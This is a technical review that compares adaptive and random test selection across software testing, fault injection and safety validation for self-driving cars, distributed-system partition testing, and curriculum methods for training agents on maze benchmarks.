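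Running fewer duplicate tests can't explain the savings in the table, because a tester who draws decimal numbers between −5,000 and 5,000 will practically never draw the same one twice. *Is adaptive random testing really better than random testing (2006)* raises this as a possible explanation for the gain.

A more serious limitation is that the random tester drew from the full range of inputs. Using some knowledge of the program to narrow that range could have saved far more tests than spacing did. For tanh, the range ran from −500 to 500. The function is almost exactly −1 or 1 outside the interval from −20 to 20, so the failing inputs probably lie inside that interval. If they do, random testing within the interval would need about 22 tests on average, compared with 307 for the adaptive method on the full range, but it would miss any defect that appears only outside it.

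### When spacing helps

Huang and colleagues list four conditions, based on earlier simulations, that favour adaptive random testing: a low failure rate, few input dimensions, a compact failing region and few failing regions.

Spacing tests apart can help more when failures are rarer, because spacing takes time to have an effect. If a quarter of all inputs fail, random testing takes four tests on average and perfect spacing takes at least 2.5, a reduction of at most 38%. If one input in a thousand fails, the largest possible reduction is almost exactly half.

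The shape of the failing region matters because the algorithm measures distance equally in every direction. Suppose the program fails only when y is between 0.50 and 0.51, whatever the value of x. Tests at (0.1, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.3) are far apart, so they count as well spread. But they have the same y, so if one passes, the other will too, and running it adds no information. If the failing region were a square of the same area, the two tests would check quite different places.

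The effect of the number of inputs is harder to see in the table. The two programs with four inputs had the largest savings, while sncndn, with two, had almost none. Simulations isolate the effect better, and geometry gives a reason to expect adaptive random testing to work less well in many dimensions. A candidate near the edge of the input space has earlier tests on only one side, so its nearest neighbour tends to be farther away and the algorithm tends to choose it. The outermost 5% on each side makes up 19% of the area of a square, but 65% of the volume of a ten-dimensional cube.

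In a high-dimensional input space, a compact failing region almost always covers the middle. For example, a cube that takes up a thousandth of the volume of a ten-dimensional unit cube has sides of length 0.501, so it must contain the centre wherever it fits. An algorithm that places more tests near the edges may therefore need more tests than random testing does.

The published simulations provide little evidence about such cases. Of the 73 papers with simulations of numerical inputs that Huang and colleagues reviewed, 96% used two dimensions, and each number of dimensions above four appeared in at most four papers. Only one paper simulated a failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000. Describing a tool error or a broken robot joint can easily take more than four numbers, so the savings in two dimensions are a poor guide to what spacing would achieve for such faults.

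Adaptive random testing also needs more computation when failure rates are low, because halving the failure rate doubles the number of tests needed and quadruples the number of distance computations. The method therefore saves the most tests when each test takes longest to choose.

### Arcuri and Briand count the computing time

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?*, argued that earlier work had avoided this problem by using simulations or programs with unreasonably high failure rates. If one input in a thousand fails and a test takes a microsecond, random testing finds a failure in about a millisecond, and halving that time is of no practical use.

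Their study used 3,727 mutants of 11 programs and ran nearly ten trillion tests. A mutant is a copy of a program with a small deliberate change. According to a passage Bertrand Meyer quotes in *Testing insights*, the part of the study about the shapes of failing regions used only the 780 mutants that were hardest to detect.

Their best-known result, reported by Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella (2024) in *Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams*, concerns a small program that classifies triangles by side length. One mutant of the program failed on about 1 input in 66,000. Random testing exposed it in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes, nearly 280,000 times as long. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of tests they needed, so the adaptive method did not make up for the time it spent computing distances.

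If adaptive random testing had halved the number of tests, it would have run about 33,000 instead of 66,000, and the distance computations would have taken a quarter as long, or about 12 minutes. That would save time overall if each test took more than about 22 milliseconds, a rough estimate for the hardware of the time. Arcuri and Briand made a similar calculation and concluded that, for the method to be worthwhile, a test would have to take 165,000 times as long as one distance computation, which they considered highly unlikely in practice. It is unlikely for a small function but common for tests that load a web page or run a driving simulation. For those tests, the main question is whether spacing reduces the number needed at all.

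Arcuri and Briand also looked at small, fixed sets of tests, where distance computations take almost no time. Adaptive random testing was slightly more likely to find a failure than random testing, but the chance remained low. For a mutant that fails as rarely as the one in the triangle program, 50 random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so even doubling that chance would help little.

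Their other criticisms were that earlier studies used few programs, inserted defects unsystematically, and mostly ignored the time spent choosing tests. They also pointed out that few studies used an automatic oracle, a program that decides whether an output is correct. This partly favours the adaptive method, because if a person has to check every output, each test takes minutes, and running fewer tests justifies a lot of computation. But nobody can check 33,000 outputs by hand, so the method would be useful mainly for defects that are fairly easy to find.

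The later survey by Huang and colleagues supports several of these criticisms. By the end of 2017, more than 55 papers had used artificial defects and only 12 had reported finding real ones. About 46% of the papers with experiments on real programs ran each method 100 times or fewer. With 100 runs, the average number of random tests needed to find a failure is uncertain by about 20% either way, which is too imprecise to detect a saving like the 11% on gammq. T. Y. Chen was an author of 62 of the 140 papers, so a large study by outsiders was especially useful.

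### Meyer's reply on real defects

Meyer had a stake in the dispute because his group at ETH had developed ARTOO, a version of adaptive random testing for object-oriented programs. ARTOO measures the distance between two objects by comparing their types, the values they contain and the objects they refer to. Arcuri and Briand had pointed out that ARTOO took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first defect, even though it needed fewer tests.

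Meyer replied that the ARTOO paper had stated this prominently and that the charge of relying on simulations or high failure rates did not apply to his group. The group tested software that people actually used. The programs contained contracts, which are conditions that must hold before or after a piece of code runs, so a broken contract revealed a failure automatically.

He also objected to drawing conclusions from artificial defects (mutants). In his experience, automatic changes to code tend to imitate typing mistakes, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus, which simple checks catch easily. He saw no evidence that mutants resemble the defects that matter, which come from errors in the programmer's reasoning, but he acknowledged that he knew of no good studies on the question.

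This is a reasonable objection to using mutants alone to estimate how much time adaptive random testing would lose in practice, because real defects could have larger or more compact failing regions. But ARTOO's own results came from real defects, and it was still slower. Meyer agreed with Arcuri and Briand that the number of tests needed to reach the first failure is not a very useful measure. He thought testers should care most about how many defects a method finds in a given time, and that ARTOO needed more work to be effective by that standard.

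### Coverage as another measure

Supporters of the method also compared how much of a program's code the tests exercise. In *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2013) ran up to 1,000 tests on each of ten Unix utilities with 90 to 842 lines of code. The adaptive method normally covered more of the code than pure random testing did with the same number of tests. They argued that this gives testers more confidence in a program even when no test fails.

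Higher coverage makes tests more likely to reveal a defect, but this comparison again holds the number of tests equal rather than the time. Random testing may cover just as much if it can run many more tests in the same time.

### Cheaper ways to spread tests

Adaptive random testing runs faster if it computes fewer distances. One approach, called forgetting, compares each candidate only with a fixed number of recent tests. The time to choose each test then stops growing, but the algorithm may choose inputs close to ones it tested long ago. Another approach stores the tests in a search tree, which can find the nearest test without checking them all, though in the worst case the algorithm still has to search the whole tree.

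*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* describes a version of the algorithm that uses a neighbour that is probably almost as close as the nearest one. It assigns each test to a bucket with a function that usually puts nearby tests in the same bucket, and compares a new candidate only with the tests in its own bucket. In simulations and on more than 30 programs, this version found failures with about as many tests as the original algorithm and was more cost-effective in every scenario. However, the original is so slow that it is easy to be more cost-effective.

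*A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs* (Barus, Chen and colleagues, 2016) presents a method that avoids pairwise comparisons. It describes each input by a few categories and defines the distance between two inputs as the number of categories in which they differ. For tool errors, the categories might be the kind of error, the affected tool and the stage of the task. A timeout in the payment tool and a timeout in the search tool, both at the start of a task, would have a distance of 1.

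The method picks the candidate with the largest total distance to all earlier tests. If 30 of 100 earlier tests were timeouts, a new timeout differs from 70 of them in that category, and the method adds up these differences across categories. Because it needs only these counts, the work per candidate stays the same however many tests have been run. Of 14 programs, the method significantly outperformed random testing on ten and did about equally well on three. Choosing tests took little longer than random selection.

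Using totals balances the categories but, unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, doesn't ensure that each new test differs from every earlier one. If 99 earlier tests were timeouts and one was a missing tool, a second missing-tool error gets a high total even if it exactly repeats the first.

### A version that can save time

Biagiola and colleagues use a similar method for inputs that are sequences, such as strings or series of clicks. The method counts how often each pair of neighbouring items has appeared in earlier tests, then chooses the candidate that would make the distribution of pairs most even, as measured by entropy.

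For example, suppose the earlier tests were "aba", "abb" and "bc". The pair "ab" appears twice, and "ba", "bb" and "bc" once each. Adding "abc" would repeat two of these pairs and give an entropy of 1.84, while adding "cab" would introduce the new pair "ca" and give 2.13, so the method would select "cab".

The first experiment compared adaptive and pure random testing on a defective program that checks whether a string reads the same backwards. Each test took about two microseconds, and pure random testing was always faster. With a delay of 10 milliseconds added to each test and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, adaptive random testing found a failure in 3.3 seconds on average, against 13.5 seconds for pure random testing. At a failure rate of about 1 in 66,000, it took 42 minutes against 101. But at a rate of 1 in 100, it was slower and needed about 20% more tests.

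At the two lowest failure rates, the method needed only about a tenth as many tests as random testing. The saving can be at most half if failures are equally likely to be anywhere, but there was only one defect here, and the method presumably happened to favour the kind of string that exposed it. The same preference could work against it on another defect, so we should not expect a tenfold saving in general.

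The experiment on six web applications is more informative. Each method had five eight-hour runs per application and was measured by the share of possible moves between pages that its tests covered. The random baseline was fairly strong because it already used some feedback, aiming each test at a move that no earlier test had covered.

| Method | Average time to choose a test | Average tests run in 8 hours | Average coverage |
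|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 s | 3,877 | 83.4% |
| Pairwise distances | 16.7 s | 1,162 | 82.1% |
| Pair counts, actions and input values | 0.58 s | 3,894 | 85.2% |
| Pair counts, actions only | 0.51 s | 3,807 | 86.4% |

A test took about four seconds to run, so the older method spent most of its eight hours computing distances. The methods based on pair counts ran about as many tests as random testing because they tended to pick shorter ones, which made up for the extra half second.

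The gain in coverage was small on average and varied a lot. On an application called phoenix, counting pairs of actions raised coverage from 76% to 90%. On the two simplest applications, random testing had the highest average, though not by a significant margin. Biagiola and colleagues emphasize that their method covered four times as many moves that no other method reached, but this is an average of 1.7 per run instead of 0.4, in applications with 29 to 212 moves. They measured coverage, not the number of defects found. Even so, the comparison gave the methods equal time and used a reasonable baseline, and the adaptive method achieved higher coverage on the applications where random testing had left room for improvement.

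### Why these results say little about training

Adaptive random testing chooses new tests based on where earlier tests fell in the input space, regardless of how well the program performed on them. The evidence for and against the method is therefore about whether spacing out tests helps, while most adaptive training methods choose conditions based on the agent's successes and failures.

Suppose an agent always handles 950 of 1,000 tool errors and sometimes fails on the other 50. A trainer who spaced the errors evenly would still use 95% of the rollouts on errors the agent has mastered. In a long run, even spacing would also produce nearly the same mix of errors as random drawing. Over 20,000 rollouts, perfect spacing gives each error exactly 20 rollouts, while random drawing gives most errors between 11 and 29.

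A tester who has seen only passes chooses new inputs unlike the ones that passed. If similar errors cause similar difficulties, a trainer who finds an error that the agent handles half the time would instead want to try others like it, since the agent can probably learn from those too. Selecting by success rate also avoids the slow running times of adaptive random testing, because it doesn't need to compare every new fault with all the old ones.

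Random variation in the agent's behaviour weakens the case for spacing, even in testing. An agent that fails on payment errors 30% of the time will pass a single test of them 70% of the time, and a tester who then moves on to different faults will miss the problem. Some tests therefore have to be repeated, which the standard algorithm never does deliberately.

Spacing is more useful when rollouts are scarce. If a team can run only 50 rollouts on a physical robot and wants to cover 50 kinds of fault, drawing a fault at random for each rollout will miss 18 of them on average, while working through a shuffled list will miss none.

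## Searching for rare failures in driving and distributed systems

Choosing tests carefully can help more with self-driving cars and distributed databases than with small programs, because each test takes longer and, for cars, also shows how close the system came to failing. But the measured gains over random testing range from none to a factor of thousands.

### Predicting which faults will cause a crash

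*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) runs Baidu's driving software, Apollo, in a simulator. Its tool, DriveFI, overwrites one of the software's variables for one camera frame, for example by setting the throttle to its maximum or deleting an obstacle. With 41 such changes and 2,400 frames, each drive has 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all would take 615 days.

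Most of these faults do no harm because the software recalculates its commands many times a second and soon corrects the error. A fault is dangerous mainly when the car has a small safety margin, which Jha and colleagues define as the distance the car can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. In one of their examples, another driver changes lanes and cuts this margin from 20 metres to 2. Raising the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment causes a crash.

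To find such moments, DriveFI first simulates each drive without faults and records every variable. For each frame and each fault, a statistical model then predicts the car's position and speed in the next frame, which determine the new safety margin. DriveFI simulates only the faults that the model predicts will turn a positive margin negative. DriveFI trained the model on an earlier round of random injections to capture how errors spread, so the search uses feedback, but only once.

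Over three drives, the model selected 561 faults in under four hours, and simulating them took another 54 hours. Of these, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. Jha and colleagues contrast this with about 5,000 random injections over several weeks, which caused no hazards.

This contrast is misleading because the random injections came largely from a different fault space. For example, 2,400 of them flipped bits in the graphics processors of another driving system, made by NVIDIA. If all 5,000 had come from the list that DriveFI searched, about eight should have hit one of the 460 known hazards. The paper's claim of a 3,690-fold speed-up is also misleading, because it compares four hours of prediction with 615 days of exhaustive simulation.

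The published figures allow a fairer comparison. DriveFI found 460 hazardous faults among the 295,200 possible in the three drives, so at least one in 640 is hazardous. At that rate, a random tester running about 390 simulations in the same 58 hours would find 0.6 hazards on average. Training DriveFI's model also required 20 to 50 random injections per fault type, which would take 5 to 13 days at nine minutes each. With that extra time, the random tester would find two to four hazards. DriveFI therefore found over a hundred times as many hazards in the same time, unless its model missed a large share of them.

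Most of this advantage comes from timing. All 460 hazards occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames, about nine seconds of driving. These were mainly moments when a pedestrian first came into view, the car began to brake, or the car was turning. Random faults injected only in those frames would cause a hazard 16% of the time, about a hundred times as often as random faults spread over the whole drive. Choosing the right variable as well raises the rate another fivefold, to 82%. A tester who injected random faults whenever the safety margin was small might get much of the benefit without the statistical model.

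### Estimating how often a car crashes

DriveFI's 82% does not measure how often Apollo would crash on the road, because the search was designed to pick bad moments. *Importance sampling* corrects for this kind of selection. It weights each result by the probability of that test in ordinary traffic divided by its probability under the tester's scheme.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 1,000, and the car under test crashes on a tenth of those trips and on no others. The true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester makes cut-ins happen on half of all simulated trips, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 trips there will be about 50 crashes, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Without the extra cut-ins, the tester would need about 530,000 trips to reach the same precision.

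The distribution that the tester draws from is called the proposal, and a bad one can produce a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the car also crashes on one in 10,000 trips without a cut-in, perhaps because it misreads a faded lane marking. The true crash rate is then 2 in 10,000. The tester's 500 trips without cut-ins have only a 5% chance of including such a crash. So 95% of the time, the estimate will be about half the true rate, but it will look precise because it is based on about 50 crashes. The other 5% of the time, a single crash with a weight of 2 will push the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but almost every one is badly off. If every simulated trip had a cut-in, crashes without a cut-in would never appear, and the estimates would be too low even on average.

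In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to find a good proposal. At each moment, the network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, while the other vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic. In a preliminary task, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because almost all its data came from moments when nothing could go wrong. Feng and colleagues discarded those moments, over 99% of all time steps, and trained on the rest.

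In natural traffic, the simulated car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests of 400 metres each. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, the factor was 940. The factor exceeded 100,000 when a real car drove on test tracks among virtual vehicles, but Feng and colleagues had simplified their model of natural traffic for those tests.

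The gain would be larger for a tester who only wanted to see crashes, which were about 20,000 times as frequent per test in the trained traffic as in natural traffic. The gain in estimating the crash rate is smaller because the crashes had unequal weights, which makes the estimate noisier. Neither figure includes the training, which ran on 500 processor cores, although the trained traffic also worked for a second car model without retraining. Both figures are relative to natural traffic, not to a proposal chosen by hand, so they don't show how much of the gain required learning.

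One of Feng and colleagues' experiments shows how training can produce a bad proposal. When the network collected its own training data, crashes became much more frequent, yet the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Once a network stops selecting a manoeuvre, its training data no longer includes the crashes that manoeuvre would cause. They corrected this by collecting the data under a fixed policy with a 1% chance of a hostile manoeuvre. They could recognize the error because they had also run 234 million tests in natural traffic, a check that usually isn't feasible for testers who need importance sampling.

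### A learning tester that only matched random testing

MORLOT is another reinforcement-learning method for testing driving software. It controls a car ahead, a pedestrian and the weather while the TransFuser driving system follows a route, and learns which actions bring TransFuser closer to breaking one of six requirements. Haq and colleagues, who developed MORLOT, reported in 2023 that it found more violations than random testing. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024).

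Giamattei and colleagues found a setting in the published code that the instructions had not originally mentioned. By default, random testing counted a collision only if the computed distance between the two objects fell to zero, while MORLOT also counted one if a sensor detected contact. They ran each method 20 times on each route, for four hours each time, and ran random testing with both ways of counting collisions.

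| Route | Average violations, MORLOT | Random, distances only | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the same collision detection, MORLOT had no significant advantage. It learned very little because it stores a separate value for each exact combination of 19 measurements and rarely encounters the same combination twice. After breaking the easier requirements, it also spent its remaining time trying to make TransFuser hit fixed objects such as traffic lights, which did not happen in any run.

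Giamattei and colleagues then tried a neural network, which can treat similar situations alike, and trained it only to cause collisions with the car ahead. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left turn. Its reward increased as the two cars got closer, and on the left turn it learned to keep them close without a collision. Rewarding near misses therefore helps find failures only where near misses tend to lead to them.

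The extra collisions also revealed little new, because on every route TransFuser crashed when the lead car stopped partly in its lane. The random tester was also weak, since only 4 of its 17 possible actions moved the lead car, and these often cancelled out, as when it steered left and then right. Holding each random action for longer might have reduced the gap somewhat without any learning, but the experiment didn't test this.

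### Why random network partitions find bugs

A distributed system runs on several machines that coordinate by exchanging messages. A network partition splits the machines into groups that can't reach each other. Jepsen, a testing tool by Kyle Kingsbury, sends random requests to a system while partitioning its network at random, and it has exposed subtle bugs in many widely used databases. This success is surprising because the number of possible combinations of requests and partitions is enormous. Majumdar and Niksic (2018) offer an explanation in *Why Is Random Testing Effective for Partition Tolerance Bugs?*

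One of their examples is a bug in Chronos, a job scheduler, that can appear when a partition separates the machine leading Chronos from the machine leading a supporting data store. The test system has five machines, and the tester doesn't know in advance which two will be the leaders. To be safe, the tests should separate each of the ten possible pairs at least once. Majumdar and Niksic call each such requirement a coverage goal. Their argument then goes as follows:

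1. Find p, the probability that one random test meets a given goal. Of the 15 ways to split five machines into two groups, 8 separate a given pair, so p = 8/15.
2. The probability that N independent tests all miss this goal is (1 − p)^N. With six partitions, it is (7/15)^6, or 1%.
3. With m goals, the probability of missing at least one is at most m(1 − p)^N. For the ten pairs, this is 10%.
4. To keep that probability below a chosen level ε, it is enough to run (ln m − ln ε)/p tests.

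In the last formula, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, so covering many more goals takes few extra tests. For example, 1,000 machines form 499,500 pairs. Each random partition separates about half of these pairs, so 22 partitions have at least an 88% chance of separating every pair.

More complicated bugs take more tests because p is smaller. One bug in etcd, a database that other software uses for coordination, lets a user read an outdated value. To trigger it, a partition must put the leader in the smaller group, which has a probability of 2/5. The larger group must then receive a request to change the value, and the smaller group a request to read it, with a combined probability of 2/75. Random tests therefore trigger the bug about once in 94 tries. Covering all five possible leaders with 80% probability takes about 302 tests, which is still practical.

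The argument shows that random tests will create certain situations, but not that these situations will reveal a bug or that the tester has a check that would detect one. Majumdar and Niksic also chose their coverage goals by studying bugs that random testing had already found. Bugs too rare for random testing would seldom appear in that sample, so the argument explains Jepsen's successes but can't be used to estimate how many bugs Jepsen misses.

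A fixed scheme can meet the goals more efficiently than random choice, also without feedback. If a tester numbers 1,000 machines in binary and splits them by the first digit, then by the second, and so on, ten partitions are certain to separate every pair.

### Bugs deep in a sequence of events

Random testing does much worse when a bug requires events in a particular order. Majumdar and Niksic describe a program with n events in a fixed order and one more that can happen at any point. If n is 1,000, a random schedule has a 1 in 1,001 chance of putting the extra event first. Two chosen schedules, one with the extra event first and one with it last, cover every possible order of any two events.

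*Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2023) describes a bug in the Dqlite database that required a particular sequence of faults and that Jepsen failed to find. Many random sequences, such as crashing several machines, hardly changed what the system did.

Adaptive search can reach such bugs in stages. *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2024) presents ModelFuzz, which tracks each test in a formal model of the system. When a test reaches a new state in the model, ModelFuzz creates variations of that test, so it doesn't have to find the whole sequence in one run. In a small program with six workers, a planted bug appeared only if a stop message arrived just before the last message in a chain. With 10,000 tests per run, random testing failed to find the bug when the chain had 20 or more messages, while ModelFuzz still found it with 40.

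ModelFuzz had mixed results on production software. In 20 runs of 12 hours each on etcd's coordination code, it reached about as many states as random testing. Both found a planted bug in every run, and random testing was faster on average, though not significantly. But only ModelFuzz found a previously unknown bug, a crash when a process tries to read a missing snapshot. On RedisRaft, which coordinates copies of the Redis database, ModelFuzz reached 2.58 times as many states as random testing. The states counted are those of the formal model that guides ModelFuzz, so this measure favours it.

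Reinforcement learning is another option, but a learner rewarded only for finding bugs has almost nothing to learn from. *Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (Borgarelli, Enea and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a bonus for reaching new states. It reports significantly better coverage and bug finding than its baselines on three systems.

Whether such learning is worthwhile depends on how long a test takes, as Böhme and Paul's thresholds suggest. In the ModelFuzz experiments, a reinforcement-learning tester reached more states than any other method on etcd, where each test lasted a second. On a small program for committing database transactions, the same tester reached 97,000 states in an hour, compared with 15.3 million for random testing and 17.7 million for ModelFuzz. Learning took longer than running the program, so the tester completed only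 about a thousandth as many tests.

### When guidance paid off

| Search | Random testing | Guide for the adaptive search | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-frame faults in Apollo | At least 1 hazard in 640 tests | Predicted safety margin | Hazards in 82% of tests |
| Highway crashes | 1 crash in 6.3 million tests | Traffic data and a measure of danger | 1 crash in 310 tests |
| TransFuser hitting the car ahead | 0.45 to 9.2 collisions in four hours | Distance between the cars | Twice as many on two routes, fewer on the third |
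| Bug late in a chain of messages | Not found with 20 or more messages | Formal model of the system | Found with 40 messages |
| Planted bug in etcd | Found in every run | Formal model of the system | No significant difference |

Adaptive search had its largest gains where random tests rarely failed, and the TransFuser results also fit this pattern. In the repeat of the original experiment, random testing caused an average of 1.5 collisions with the car ahead on the straight route and 0.45 on the right turn. The neural network later helped on both routes. It did worse on the left turn, where random testing had already caused an average of 9.2 collisions.

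Even when failures are rare, an adaptive search needs some measure of whether it is getting closer to one. Stopping distance works very well for a car because physics determines when a collision becomes unavoidable. The distance between two cars works less well, as the left turn showed. Testers may have no comparable measure for network partitions, but random tests meet the goals so often that an adaptive search could improve little on them.

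### Counting causes and checking that failures are real

Every comparison also depends on what counts as a failure. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separately measures the share of generated simulations that end in a collision and how much of the full range of possible failures they cover. A generator that produced the same collision every time would score 100% on the first measure and close to zero on the second. The paper's baseline is another adaptive method, so its results don't show whether either method beats random testing.

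A simulator may produce an impossible movement that looks like a dangerous event, and a search that favours danger may pick many such errors. *WM-Cov* (2026) compares six ways to select driving tests, including random selection, with 100 tests each. To allow for these errors, it counts valid failures, distinct failure modes and invalid failures separately, and treats invalid failures as a weakness of the method. DriveFI's hazards came from real runs of Apollo in a simulator, but the 460 hazards in 68 frames are probably only a few separate problems.

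Equal budgets are harder to define when a method also tests a proxy, a stand-in that takes fewer resources to run than the target system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) compares adaptive and random selection on driving, robot-arm and four-legged-robot tasks, with a fixed number of target runs and a separate budget for proxy runs. Random selection needs no proxy, so counting only target runs is fair only if proxy runs use almost no resources. If a proxy run uses a tenth of the resources of a target run, 1,000 proxy runs use as much as 100 more random tests of the target would.

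## Maze benchmarks and the re-tuned random baseline

Researchers have mostly tested adaptive selection, in which a program chooses an agent's training levels, on small mazes. Until 2024, it usually beat uniform randomization in published comparisons, often by a wide margin. Then a new code library included a more carefully implemented random baseline, and most of the advantage disappeared. In later studies, adaptive methods with better ways of scoring levels beat the baseline again.

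In the standard task, an agent walks through a grid of about 13 by 13 squares. It sees only the five-by-five block in front of it, and it can step forward, turn left or turn right. It earns a reward only if it reaches the goal, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner. A level is one arrangement of walls, start and goal. After training, researchers usually test the agent on hand-designed mazes such as Labyrinth and SixteenRooms. Random wall placement rarely produces long corridors like the ones in these mazes, and it sometimes walls off the goal.

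### PAIRED: a second agent to measure regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED, which trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train. The antagonist is a second agent playing the same mazes, and the adversary builds the mazes. Each round has four steps:

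1. The adversary places the agent, the goal and the walls, one object at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The learning algorithm rewards the adversary and the antagonist for high regret, and the protagonist for low regret.

If the antagonist's returns are 0, 0 and 0.8 and the protagonist's are 0, 0 and 0.3, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Both agents get zero in an impossible maze, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. It gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist fails, because the antagonist earns more on a short route.

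Dennis and colleagues tested five training runs of each method, with ten trials per maze. PAIRED solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another hard maze in 18%. Uniform randomization never solved either maze.

PAIRED learns slowly because the adversary gets a single reward after placing dozens of objects, and that reward doesn't show which placements mattered. The antagonist can also skew the adversary's training. In a car-racing task, the adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on easy ones.

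### PLR and ACCEL: keeping the useful levels

Prioritized level replay, or PLR, has no network that builds levels. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, proposed drawing levels at random and going back to the useful ones. At each round, the method does one of two things:

- With some probability, often one half, it replays levels from a store. It favours those with high scores and those it has not played recently.
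- Otherwise it draws new random levels and runs the agent on them.

In either case the agent learns from the rollouts, and the method updates the scores. Once the store is full, a new level is added only if it scores higher than a level already there.

Many versions choose stored levels by rank, with probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). The top level comes up twice as often as the second at β = 1, and about ten times as often at β = 0.3, a common setting. For a finite list of levels, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes a version that raises the probability of replay as the agent sees more of the list. With 1,000 tool errors, this version would replay 30% of the time once the agent had seen 300 of them.

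*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced robust PLR, in which the agent no longer learns from new random levels, which serve only to fill the store. The aim was a stronger minimax-regret guarantee. The paper proves that under ordinary PLR, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns, where p is the replay probability. With p = 0.5 and returns between 0 and 1, that margin is 1, which guarantees nothing. Learning only from replayed levels removes the margin.

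ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds an editing step. After replaying a batch of levels, it makes small random changes to them, such as adding or removing a few walls, runs the agent on the edited levels, and stores those that score well. Difficulty can build up over many edits, so the method doesn't have to find a hard but solvable maze in one random draw.

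### Two formulas for estimating regret

PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own predictions. Alongside its policy, the agent learns a value function V, which predicts how much reward it will still collect from what it currently sees. Let o_t be the observation at step t, r_t the reward, T the length of the episode and γ a discount slightly below 1 for later rewards. The prediction error at step t is

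δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t).

*Positive value loss* (PVL) adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with zero, and averages over the episode:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k, 0).

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors receive. If γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is the reward the agent went on to collect minus the reward it had predicted.

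*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever had on that level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)).

Suppose the agent predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 at three successive steps and then reaches the goal for a reward of 0.9. Ignoring discounting, it did better than predicted by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so PVL is their average, 0.37. If it fails instead, it does worse than predicted at every step and PVL is zero. MaxMC is 0.37 in both cases, provided the agent has earned 0.9 on this maze before. On an impossible maze R_max is zero, so MaxMC is zero or less as long as the predictions are not negative.

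Both formulas depend on accurate predictions. If the agent solves a maze every time for a reward of 0.9 but keeps predicting 0.6, both scores are 0.3. The maze looks useful although the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

### The early comparisons

Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times on mazes. Robust PLR solved significantly more of the test mazes than uniform randomization did. But they compared the two after equal numbers of policy updates. Robust PLR uses about half its rollouts for scoring, so it took about twice as many environment steps.

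The car-racing result is stronger evidence. Each method trained for 5 million steps and was tested on 20 tracks copied from Formula One. Robust PLR beat uniform randomization significantly, even though it learned from only half of its steps. The agent got rewards throughout each lap, and uniform randomization did moderately well, better than PAIRED.

### JaxUED and the stronger baseline

Coward and colleagues rewrote all these methods in JaxUED and compared the results with those of two earlier libraries. The table gives the average share of test mazes solved, with the standard deviation over ten runs.

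| Library | Uniform randomization | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCD (2021) | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.13 | – | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.03 |
| minimax (2023) | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | – | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| JaxUED (2024) | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |
| JaxUED, at most 25 walls | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.17 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | – |

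The adaptive methods scored about the same as before, while uniform randomization gained 7 to 14 percentage points. The old gaps came from a weak baseline, not from noise. In DCD, robust PLR had led uniform randomization by more than four standard errors.

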